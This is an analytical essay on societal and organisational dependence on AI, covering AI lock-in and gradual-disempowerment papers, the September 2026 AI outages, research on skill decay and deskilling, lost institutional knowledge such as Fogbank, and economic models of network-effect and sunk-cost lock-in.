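Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human oversight would be a sufficient safeguard. They expect AI labour to be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely, and they expect firms that insist on strict oversight to lose business to firms that don't. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, disputed the wider argument in a public comment on the paper. He doubted that the failure it describes is plausible if developers can cheaply make individual AI systems follow their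 designers' intentions.

Greenblatt has a point about people failing to notice what is happening. A regulator with a trustworthy AI adviser could ask how long a return to manual dispatch would take and order the operator to keep enough staff. But the regulator would have to ask while there was still time to act, and it would need a way to know that the adviser was trustworthy, which an evaluator who cannot judge the planner's work doesn't yet have.

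In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues focus on interruption. They use "AI lock-in" to mean excessive reliance on AI that erodes human skills, weakens people's capacity to function independently and leaves society vulnerable when AI systems become unavailable or compromised. Economists usually define lock-in by the cost of leaving instead. Kim and colleagues argue from detailed scenarios that AI lock-in is already emerging at the individual, societal and national levels, and that service disruptions or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They offer guidance on mitigating it at each level, and are more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues, who say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

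The four papers would lead an evaluator to ask different questions about the grid. Hendrycks and colleagues would have it ask what would break if the operator switched the AI system off. Barnett would ask whether voters who relied on that system would still accept limits on AI development. Kim and colleagues would worry more about a foreign supplier cutting off the service during a political dispute. Kulveit and colleagues would be concerned even if the system never failed and nobody wanted to remove it, because the dispatchers could no longer influence the operator by threatening to strike.

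### Would competition between suppliers keep exit possible?

One reply to worries about dependence is that an operator can always turn to another supplier. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, similarly advises companies to use models from several suppliers and to prepare fallback workflows.

Competition between suppliers makes it easier to replace one AI system with another. It doesn't reduce competition between the firms that use AI, which Hendrycks et al. and Kulveit et al. both identify as a cause of dependence. A grid operator with five AI suppliers and no human dispatchers could replace any one supplier, but it could not run the grid without AI. Switching suppliers may be enough if one raises its prices or goes bankrupt. It wouldn't be enough if all five systems shared a flaw or a government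 ordered them all withdrawn.

Switching also takes preparation. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC says in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that organisations that rely heavily on AI currently have few ways to guarantee continuous service. He recommends arranging ways to move work between models, but as far as he knows, users cannot simply transfer login credentials or the state of a conversation between them. According to ITPro, the fallback may be another model, a reduced service or a temporary return to manual work, and organisations should design and test it in advance.

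### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, three competing AI companies had outages: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and xAI, also known as SpaceXAI (maker of Grok). Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that such outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

Anthropic reported errors in several Claude models at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, according to ITPro. Grok failed at about 6:30, and ChatGPT users began having problems about an hour later. ITPro reports that OpenAI's outage ended at 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55. Grok was down the longest, for three hours and 37 minutes according to the incident record cited in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

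The causes of the outages are only partly known. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its unnamed "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI but, according to Engadget, had not said whether the Memphis failure caused its own problems. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Neither that explanation nor any published evidence supports some users' suggestion that people locked out of Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it.

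If the Memphis failure did affect Claude, a customer who bought both Claude and Grok as a safeguard would have had less protection than it thought. Dai complained that customers cannot judge this risk when suppliers don't explain overlapping failures. He wants companies to map both their suppliers and the infrastructure those suppliers rely on.

The outages affected many people. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of failures, received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. That was the most for the service in over a year, although the number of reports is not the number of users affected. Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, blamed the Grok and Claude failures for its own disruption. Duke University's IT office posted running updates and told people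 with continuing problems to contact its service desk, according to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026).

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini models and Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, seemed unaffected during the outage, though some users reported trouble with Gemini. eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates* described a separate ChatGPT outage in which Gemini and Claude remained mostly stable and took in some of the displaced users. Competition between suppliers helps when only one of them fails.

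There is much less information about how organisations got their work done that morning. Neither ITPro nor Engadget reported that a utility, hospital or transport operator lost a service. This could mean that such organisations had good fallbacks, could wait three hours, or did not use these systems for anything essential.

### AI as an aid and AI as the operator

An AI system operates a service if the service would stop without it, and is an aid if a person does the task and would only do it more slowly or less well without help. A dispatcher who asks a chatbot to summarise a maintenance report is using an aid, while the AI system in the invented grid operates the service.

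Most of the evidence concerns AI that assists with a service rather than running it. Yu told ITPro that AI is still usually an accelerator and not a core component of how applications work. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy writing about a Claude outage in June, warned that when a supplier fails, customer support bots stop responding and data pipelines that rely on language models freeze. In these examples, AI operates part of a service, but Thoughtworks presents them as general consequences and doesn't measure how common they are.

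Losing a system that only assists staff can also cause harm. In *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains*, Xu, Velez and colleagues (2026) studied disruptions to AI in office and professional work and concluded that they may impair people's thinking and judgement, beyond the immediate loss of help. That would slow an organisation's recovery, but its staff would still be doing the work.

Adoption figures don't distinguish firms that depend on AI from firms that could easily stop using it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. That figure counts a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that uses an AI system to run its whole warehouse. To measure dependence, researchers would have to ask how long each firm could keep operating without AI and what its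 customers would lose in the meantime.

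## How do people and organisations lose the ability to take work back?

People lose the ability to do a job mainly by not doing it. Organisations can also lose it when experienced staff leave, records are incomplete, or nobody trains successors.

### Why watching a system is not practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which often includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over then requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, but physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic plant may have become, in effect, an inexperienced one.

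The same is true of knowledge. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A dispatcher who suddenly had to take over a failing grid would lack that current knowledge, however skilled she was.

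Supervising the system is no substitute for doing the work. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people couldn't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

She also saw why the damage might show up late. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of her day, and she reported concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If the invented grid operator ran an exit drill in its first year with the AI system, the drill would mostly test what its dispatchers had learned before the system arrived.

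She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Simulators and written procedures cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to include general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

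### How long does a 30-day clause remain usable?

Bainbridge didn't estimate how fast skills fade, but a simple model shows why the rate matters. Suppose that an unused skill loses half its strength every h years. The share left after t years is then

skill = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose also that h is two years and that a dispatcher needs 70% of her original skill to take over safely. She falls below that level after 2 × log₂(1/0.7) years, or about 12 months. From then on, the 30-day clause can't be used safely in practice, even if every dispatcher is still on the payroll. By year six she has an eighth of her original skill left.

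The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. The table shows how many years pass before skill falls too low.

| Half-life of unused skill | If takeover needs 90% | If it needs 70% | If it needs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 10 years | 1.5 | 5.1 | 10 |

Real forgetting rarely follows such a neat curve. Harry Bahrick's *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984) tested people up to 50 years after they had studied Spanish at school. They forgot a lot in the first few years but kept much of the rest for decades. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur and colleagues, 1998) pooled earlier experiments and found an average loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. Losses were larger for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. Many participants in those experiments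 had only recently learned the tasks, so the results may overstate the loss for someone with 20 years in a control room.

The model also leaves out relearning, which is usually faster than first learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that relearning lists of nonsense syllables after a month took him about a fifth less time than learning them had. A dispatcher could use the notice period to practise. If a refresher course closes half of her remaining skill gap every 60 days, she can start the notice period at 58% and finish it at 70%. The clause then stays usable for about 19 months instead of 12.

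If the course closes half the gap every 17 days, 30 days is enough no matter how much she has forgotten. An evaluator therefore needs to know how quickly former dispatchers relearn the job, as well as how quickly they forget it. The advantage of relearning is lost when those dispatchers leave, because their replacements never learned the job.

### Pilots keep some skills better than others

Airline pilots are a good test case because autopilots have flown most of their routine hours for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display,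 deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

The study was small and didn't test the same pilots before they got used to automation, so it can't show how much any of them had lost. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about hand-flying. It compared pilots with different amounts of recent practice on a manual landing approach and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills.

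Dispatching a power grid is almost entirely cognitive work. If dispatchers' skills fade the way pilots' cognitive skills do, they might still be able to operate the consoles long after they had lost the ability to judge which line would overload next. A drill on a quiet afternoon would mostly test whether they could operate the consoles, so it could miss the loss of judgment.

### Did AI make experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy?

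The best-known study of professionals working without AI after getting used to it is about colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. They look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).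 The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. The drop was largest at the two centres with the highest earlier rates, which could mean those rates had been unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a drop, but they ask for prospective trials before anyone generalises from the result. Venet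 Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The results with AI are a further reason for caution. Doctors using the system had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than their rate before it arrived. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. Perhaps the doctors had become worse and the AI only partly made up for it. Or perhaps something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, reduced detection both with and without AI.

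Even if AI was the cause, three months is a short time to forget a skill built over decades. The researchers suspect that doctors who are used to AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without it. Doctors might recover from that within weeks, but the study didn't follow them after the centres stopped using the system.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and those with lower rates showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,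 calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system and that the study left out beginners. It also wrongly reports that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, although everyone in that study was experienced.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes the reassurance. In Okumura's data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The comparison casts doubt on the detection rate as a measure of the skill that matters most, and an evaluator who tested dispatchers on a convenient proxy could make the same mistake. However, the comparison provides little evidence about whether unassisted skill declined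 over time, and the patients may have differed because they were not randomly assigned to rooms.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched the medical literature in the summer of 2026 for evidence on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Of the nine main studies he appraised, only the Polish one examined whether doctors keep their ability to work without AI. He concluded that such studies don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. He selected the studies by himself and didn't aim to be exhaustive. AI may have made experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy, but nobody has yet shown that the effect is permanent.

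### People who never learn the skill

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* uses the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the start and never develop the expertise. The experimental evidence for never-skilling is stronger than for deskilling, because researchers can assign learners to groups at random.

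In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers learned Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, according to The Decoder, and the others had only documentation and web search. After two coding tasks, everyone took a quiz. Anthropic, which published the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The largest gap was on debugging, the skill an engineer needs to catch an AI system's mistakes. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

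Scores were 17 percentage points lower with AI, a gap of about a quarter of the control group's score, though InfoQ (2026) and others described it as 17%. InfoQ also reports that engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate their code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't show that asking conceptual questions would have helped the second group. Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in a short session, not how good they would be after a year on the job.

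Performance can drop within a single session even when people have nothing new to learn. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with AI help. Everyone did the last three problems alone. Those who had lost the AI solved 76% of these and the control group solved 89%. The group that had lost the AI also skipped more problems. People don't forget how to read in one session, so the cause was probably lower effort or persistence, which the Polish researchers also suspected in their doctors.

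The assistant's design seems to matter. Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), found that school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did 17% worse than a control group on a mathematics exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did about as well as the control group. A supplier could similarly build a dispatch system that has dispatchers enter their own decision before it shows its own, though that would slow down a system whose advantage is speed.

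### Does a threshold of no return exist?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim that once AI becomes good enough, human capability collapses abruptly and almost irreversibly. Their model follows two quantities between 0 and 1: people's capability, H, and the share of work they delegate to AI, D. Capability changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the share of work they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach full mastery. They forget at a rate set by β, in proportion to how much they delegate. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI system's capability, K, exceeds the person's, and when other people delegate.

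Under these rules, a person who does all the work keeps full skill, and one who delegates everything ends up with none. The paper calls the second outcome an absorbing state. Someone who no longer practises can't rebuild the skill that would give them a reason to stop delegating.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps for 50 values of K. Average capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where the curve was steepest, but any curve that falls unevenly has a steepest point. In their equations without random noise, the change comes at K = 1, and the noise they added to the simulation lowered that figure. Measured by exam-style benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached a K of 0.86 in March 2023, and the leading models had reached 0.94 by mid-2024. If the threshold applied to professional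 work in general, much of that work would have crossed it years ago.

The data can't support the threshold either, as Park and colleagues partly admit. For each of four fields, they estimated the forgetting rate from one reported decline, and adjusting one parameter can always fit a single number exactly. For colonoscopy, they used the Polish result and assumed continuous AI assistance, although the doctors did nearly half the examinations in that period without it. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% fall in pilots' average skill. They also cite *Flying the Needles* as evidence that pilots retain motor skills, although it concludes that automation erodes them.

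Park and colleagues' largest dataset is school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Their model fits these scores well with only three parameters. But students took the last of these tests before ChatGPT existed, and scores may have fallen for many other reasons. Park and colleagues say their evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

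The claim about recovery has a different problem. The paper's supplement puts the time needed to climb from no skill to half of full skill, with the AI removed, at about 2,000 time units, and the main text speaks of centuries. That estimate seems to hold learning at its very slow starting speed. In the equation, learning accelerates as skill returns. With their values of 0.05 for α and 0.01 for ε, solving it gives

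time = ln(0.51 / (0.5 × 0.01)) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units

A separate analysis of recovery in the main text gives 78 time units. With β at 0.05, in the middle of the tested range, people who delegate everything take 92 time units to fall from full skill to 1%. Recovering to half skill would take about as long.

An operator can also leave the absorbing state by deciding to withdraw its AI system, which sets D to 0 and restarts learning, so the state is absorbing only if nobody ever makes that decision.

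The model still captures a reasonable worry about practice. With K at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI raised capability by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31, so people would still have lost more than two thirds of their skill. The assumption that learning depends on existing skill is also more plausible for a whole profession than for one person. A dispatcher who has forgotten everything can ask a colleague, but if all her colleagues have forgotten too, they would have to relearn the work from written records.

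### Why written records are not enough

Documents alone may not preserve a skill, although organisations often rely on them when they worry about losing it. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed American weapons designers and studied the history of several national programmes. The designers used detailed computer simulations but needed judgement to decide when to trust the results. They had acquired that judgement by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with real explosions. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers also stopped designing and retired without training successors, the ability to build the weapons could disappear even though the documents survived.

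As evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed to countries that already had much of the information. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had helped to build it. Both still took longer than the Los Alamos laboratory to produce their first bomb. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a determined state could reinvent the weapons, and that later technology might make this easier, but they claim it would have to redo much of the work. For an operator with 30 days, that would be as bad as losing the knowledge for good.

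The US government struggled to resume making a material it had once produced for its own nuclear warheads. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The government made it until the late 1980s and needed more when it began refurbishing the warheads. *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program*, a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank and that almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. The problem helped to delay the refurbishment programme by about a year, and the agency spent $69 million solving it.

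Better records might not have been enough to reproduce Fogbank. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an account from Los Alamos, describes how workers built a new facility and followed the old process, but got a product that didn't always meet the standard. They eventually found that the material needed an impurity that had been in one of the original ingredients, and that the modern ingredient was cleaned in a way that removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or told anyone.

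The laboratories did learn to make Fogbank again, given time, money and existing warheads for comparison. An electricity system probably also depends on details whose importance nobody knows, as Fogbank depended on the impurity. For example, a dispatcher might always start one old plant early on cold mornings, without knowing that this prevents a voltage problem at the far end of the line. The written procedure would record at most the start-up time, so a new team would have no reason to keep starting the plant early.

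### How quickly do organisations forget?

Economists have tried to measure the rate of this loss. In manufacturing, the labour needed for each unit usually falls as a firm gains experience, a pattern called a learning curve. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, between 1970 and 1984. An ordinary learning curve fitted the data badly because the labour needed for each aircraft rose again after Lockheed cut production.

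Benkard therefore modelled the firm's accumulated experience as fading over time. He estimated a loss of about 4% a month, which compounds to 39% a year. An organisation that stopped the work entirely and lost experience at that rate would have about 5% of it left after six years.

An organisation with 5% of its former experience could still do more than 5% of the work. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed for a job by 20%, a common rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing. The organisation would then need about 2.6 times as many hours for the same job. An aircraft factory can deliver late and absorb the cost, but a grid operator can't take 2.6 times as long to respond to a failed power line. It might be able to put more people on each shift.

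Benkard studied one product at one firm, and dispatch may differ. Lockheed also kept building aircraft throughout, so we can only guess how quickly skills are lost after a complete stop. Much of Lockheed's loss probably came from layoffs and from moving workers between jobs, rather than from workers forgetting how to do their jobs. An operator that kept its dispatchers together could lose skills more slowly than Lockheed did.

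### Where would the next experts come from?

An organisation that keeps its current experts may still run out of them if it stops hiring. Suppose the grid operator needs eight years to train a recruit to lead a shift through a rare emergency, and it stops hiring on the day the AI system takes over. Recruits already in training keep qualifying for the next eight years, so the shortage is hard to see. If the operator starts hiring again in year six, its first new shift leaders qualify in year 14, after six years in which nobody has qualified.

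The operator could hire experienced people from neighbouring grids, unless those grids had also stopped training recruits. Each operator may be counting on hiring from the others when none of them is training anyone. Training is a weak investment for a single employer anyway, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Employers have traditionally recovered some of the cost from the routine work that juniors do while learning. If AI does that work, employers have to pay juniors for years before they are useful.

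Fewer young people appear to be getting started in the jobs most exposed to AI. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records. It found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall. In the August 2026 update, the gap between these young workers and their peers was 19%, although the economists found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

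Economists disagree about the cause. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would have hurt young software developers with or without AI. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firm, and the gap remained. This accounts for shocks that affect everyone in a firm equally, but not for those that lead it to cut junior developers in particular. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. But they looked mostly at people who already had jobs, and employers can stop hiring juniors without changing existing workers' hours.

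If high interest rates are the cause of low hiring, it should recover when they fall, whereas AI could keep it low. But in either case, a 23-year-old who can't get a control room job in 2026 won't be an experienced dispatcher in 2034, so the effect on expertise is much the same for the people who would have started work in these years.

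## How do network effects and sunk investment hold a choice in place?

An organisation that could leave a system may still stay because others use it or because the organisation has already paid for it. In simple economic models of both causes, people can get stuck with a poor choice even when everyone behaves sensibly.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The best-known model of lock-in by chance comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. He set out an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), but most economists cite the version published in the *Economic Journal* in 1989.

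Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them, on average, are of type R and naturally prefer A, while the others are of type S and naturally prefer B. Each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because its users benefit from compatible equipment. The payoffs are:

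| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r and s are what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. At first, all adopters pick their natural favourite. A's lead, d = n_A − n_B, therefore rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if someone were tossing a coin. This is a random walk, and it ends when one technology is far enough ahead to attract both types. Type S switches to A when

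d > (b_S − a_S) / s

and type R switches to B when

d < −(a_R − b_R) / r

From then on every newcomer chooses the leader, so the lead can only grow.

Suppose grid operators choose in turn between two AI dispatch systems, A and B, and each operator is equally likely to prefer either one. An operator's preferred system gets 4 points, each system gets 1 point for every earlier adopter, and operators choose their favourite in a tie. Once one system leads by five adopters, every later operator chooses it. This takes 25 adoptions on average, and either system is equally likely to win. There is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five operators all prefer A, which would lock it in after five adoptions. If operators who prefer B gave their preference only 2 points, A would need a lead of three and would win five times out of eight.

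If payoffs didn't depend on adoption, the two technologies' market shares would drift towards half each. They would also share the market if payoffs fell as adoption grew, because newcomers would move to whichever was behind. The order in which early adopters arrive has a permanent effect only when payoffs rise with adoption. Arthur points out that the winner may be the worse technology in the long run, and that even an observer who knew everyone's preferences couldn't predict which would win.

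Small subsidies then stop working. When A leads by ten in the grid example, a type S operator gets 6 points more from A than from B, so offering it 5 points to choose B doesn't change its choice. A subsidy large enough to work could shift the whole market to B, which makes it hard for a government to keep both in use.

### Which of Arthur's assumptions matter?

The model is about newcomers' choices, and it explains how a working alternative can disappear from the market before existing users want one. It can't explain why those users stay, because it assumes that adopters can never leave and that later adoptions don't affect their payoffs.

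Payoffs also have to keep rising. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if payoffs level off. He expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market, because good dam sites and other inputs become scarce as more people use them.

Economists disagree most about the assumptions that adopters ignore the future and that nobody owns the technologies. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis discuss an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, although everyone would get more from B once it had over 30 users. If adopters know this and expect many others to join, they can all choose B from the start. If only a few people know it, one of them could buy the rights to B, subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. Choosing A is therefore an avoidable mistake only if someone knows that B is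 better but no one manages to profit from that knowledge.

Liebowitz and Margolis offer home video recorders as evidence. Sony's Betamax had almost no competition in the United States for nearly two years, but the rival VHS format outsold it within months of its American launch in 1977, largely because VHS tapes could record for longer. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical restatement of the model, lists VHS as an inferior technology that won through lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument, since Betamax had the early lead and lost it.

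Their reply is weaker when the owner of the better technology can't charge for its advantage. Suppose dispatch system B is safer for the public but no more profitable for the operators who buy it. Its supplier then has no later profits to fund the subsidy.

Liebowitz and Margolis also treat a choice as efficient if nobody could have known at the time that another was better, even if people later regret it and find it costly to change. That is a fair way to judge whether a market has failed, but an evaluator is concerned with whether people can still change course once they regret the choice.

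### Why nobody leaves alone

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's 1985 paper *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* models firms that share an old standard and are deciding whether to move to a new one. Each firm's payoff depends on what the others do.

Suppose 100 firms use system A. Each user of A gets a benefit of 4 plus 0.1 times the number of firms using A. Each user of system B gets 9 plus 0.1 times the number of firms using B. Every firm now gets 14, and every firm would get 19 if they all moved to B. But a firm that moved alone would get only 9.1.

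| Firms that move to B | Payoff to each firm that moves | Payoff to one of them if it had stayed on A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| 26 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 51 | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 19.0 | 4.1 |

At least 26 firms must move together before each of them does better by moving than by staying behind. If each move costs 3, the number rises to 41. The move is then harder to start, even though every firm would still end up with 16 instead of 14 if they all moved.

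A group of 26 firms gains from moving only if others follow, because each firm earns 11.6 at first, less than the 14 it earned before. A group that couldn't count on anyone following would need 51 members, or 81 if each move cost 3.

Farrell and Saloner found that such firms can still escape if they decide in turn and all know each other's payoffs. The last firm would follow the other 99. The firm before it knows this and would follow too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, so the first can move knowing that the rest will follow. But when firms are unsure what the others want, each may wait for someone else to go first, even though all of them would like to move. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess inertia*. Communication removes the inertia when all the firms want the same thing, but can make it worse when their preferences differ.

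An evaluator who reads contracts one at a time would miss this lock-in. If the 100 firms are grid operators that exchange schedules through system A, each could have a valid 30-day exit clause and enough trained staff to use it. The evaluator would find 100 open exits, but an operator that left alone would lose about a third of its payoff, and its managers cannot order 25 others to leave with it.

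*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) argues that the first users to switch bear most of the burden of incompatibility during the change. It also describes the opposite problem, *excess momentum*, in which users switch too readily because those who stay on the old system will be stranded. An operator that preferred human dispatchers might have to give them up if its neighbours no longer had anyone to answer the phone.

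One way out of the trap is for the owner of system B to pay firms to move, as Liebowitz and Margolis suggest. If the 100 firms moved one at a time and each considered only what it would earn at that moment, the first would need a payment of 4.9, the second 4.7, and so on until the 26th moved without payment. The payments would total about 62.5, far less than the 500 that the firms would gain.

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) discusses others, including negotiation in a standards body and converters, which let users of one system work with users of another. A converter doesn't have to be very good. If it gave a lone user of B half the benefit of being connected to the 99 firms still on A, that user would earn 14.05, just enough to make switching alone worthwhile.

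### When it makes sense to keep a bad investment

Past spending can also hold a choice in place when an organisation has no network to leave. Suppose a company spent 100 on a plant that costs 6 a year to run. A new technology could then do the same work for 9 a year, including the cost of building it. The company should keep the old plant, because switching would raise its future spending from 6 to 9 a year.

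Yet the old plant was by far the worse choice, and a company that had known about the new technology should never have built it. If capital costs 10% a year, the 100 spent on the plant adds 10 a year to the 6 for running it, for a full cost of 16. Liebowitz and Margolis regard this as ordinary economics, and they are right that the company makes no error by keeping the old plant.

The part of the 100 that the company can't get back keeps it from switching. If it could sell the plant for 50, keeping the plant would cost 11 a year in total, including the 5 it could earn on that money, and the company should switch. The break-even resale price is 30. Equipment that other people would buy is therefore easier to give up than equipment built for one purpose, even if both cost the same.

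Sunk investment is likely to make a mistaken choice harder to correct later. Suppose a planner proposes a system with a high initial cost and low running costs. By year six, the initial cost has been spent, and the managers could show that keeping the system is cheaper than any alternative. They would be right even if the plan had been a mistake from the start.

### Continuing because you have already paid

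People also tend to continue with something because they have already spent money on it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this at a university theatre that sold season tickets at either full price or a randomly assigned discount. Buyers who had paid more went to more plays over the next six months, although the tickets were otherwise the same.

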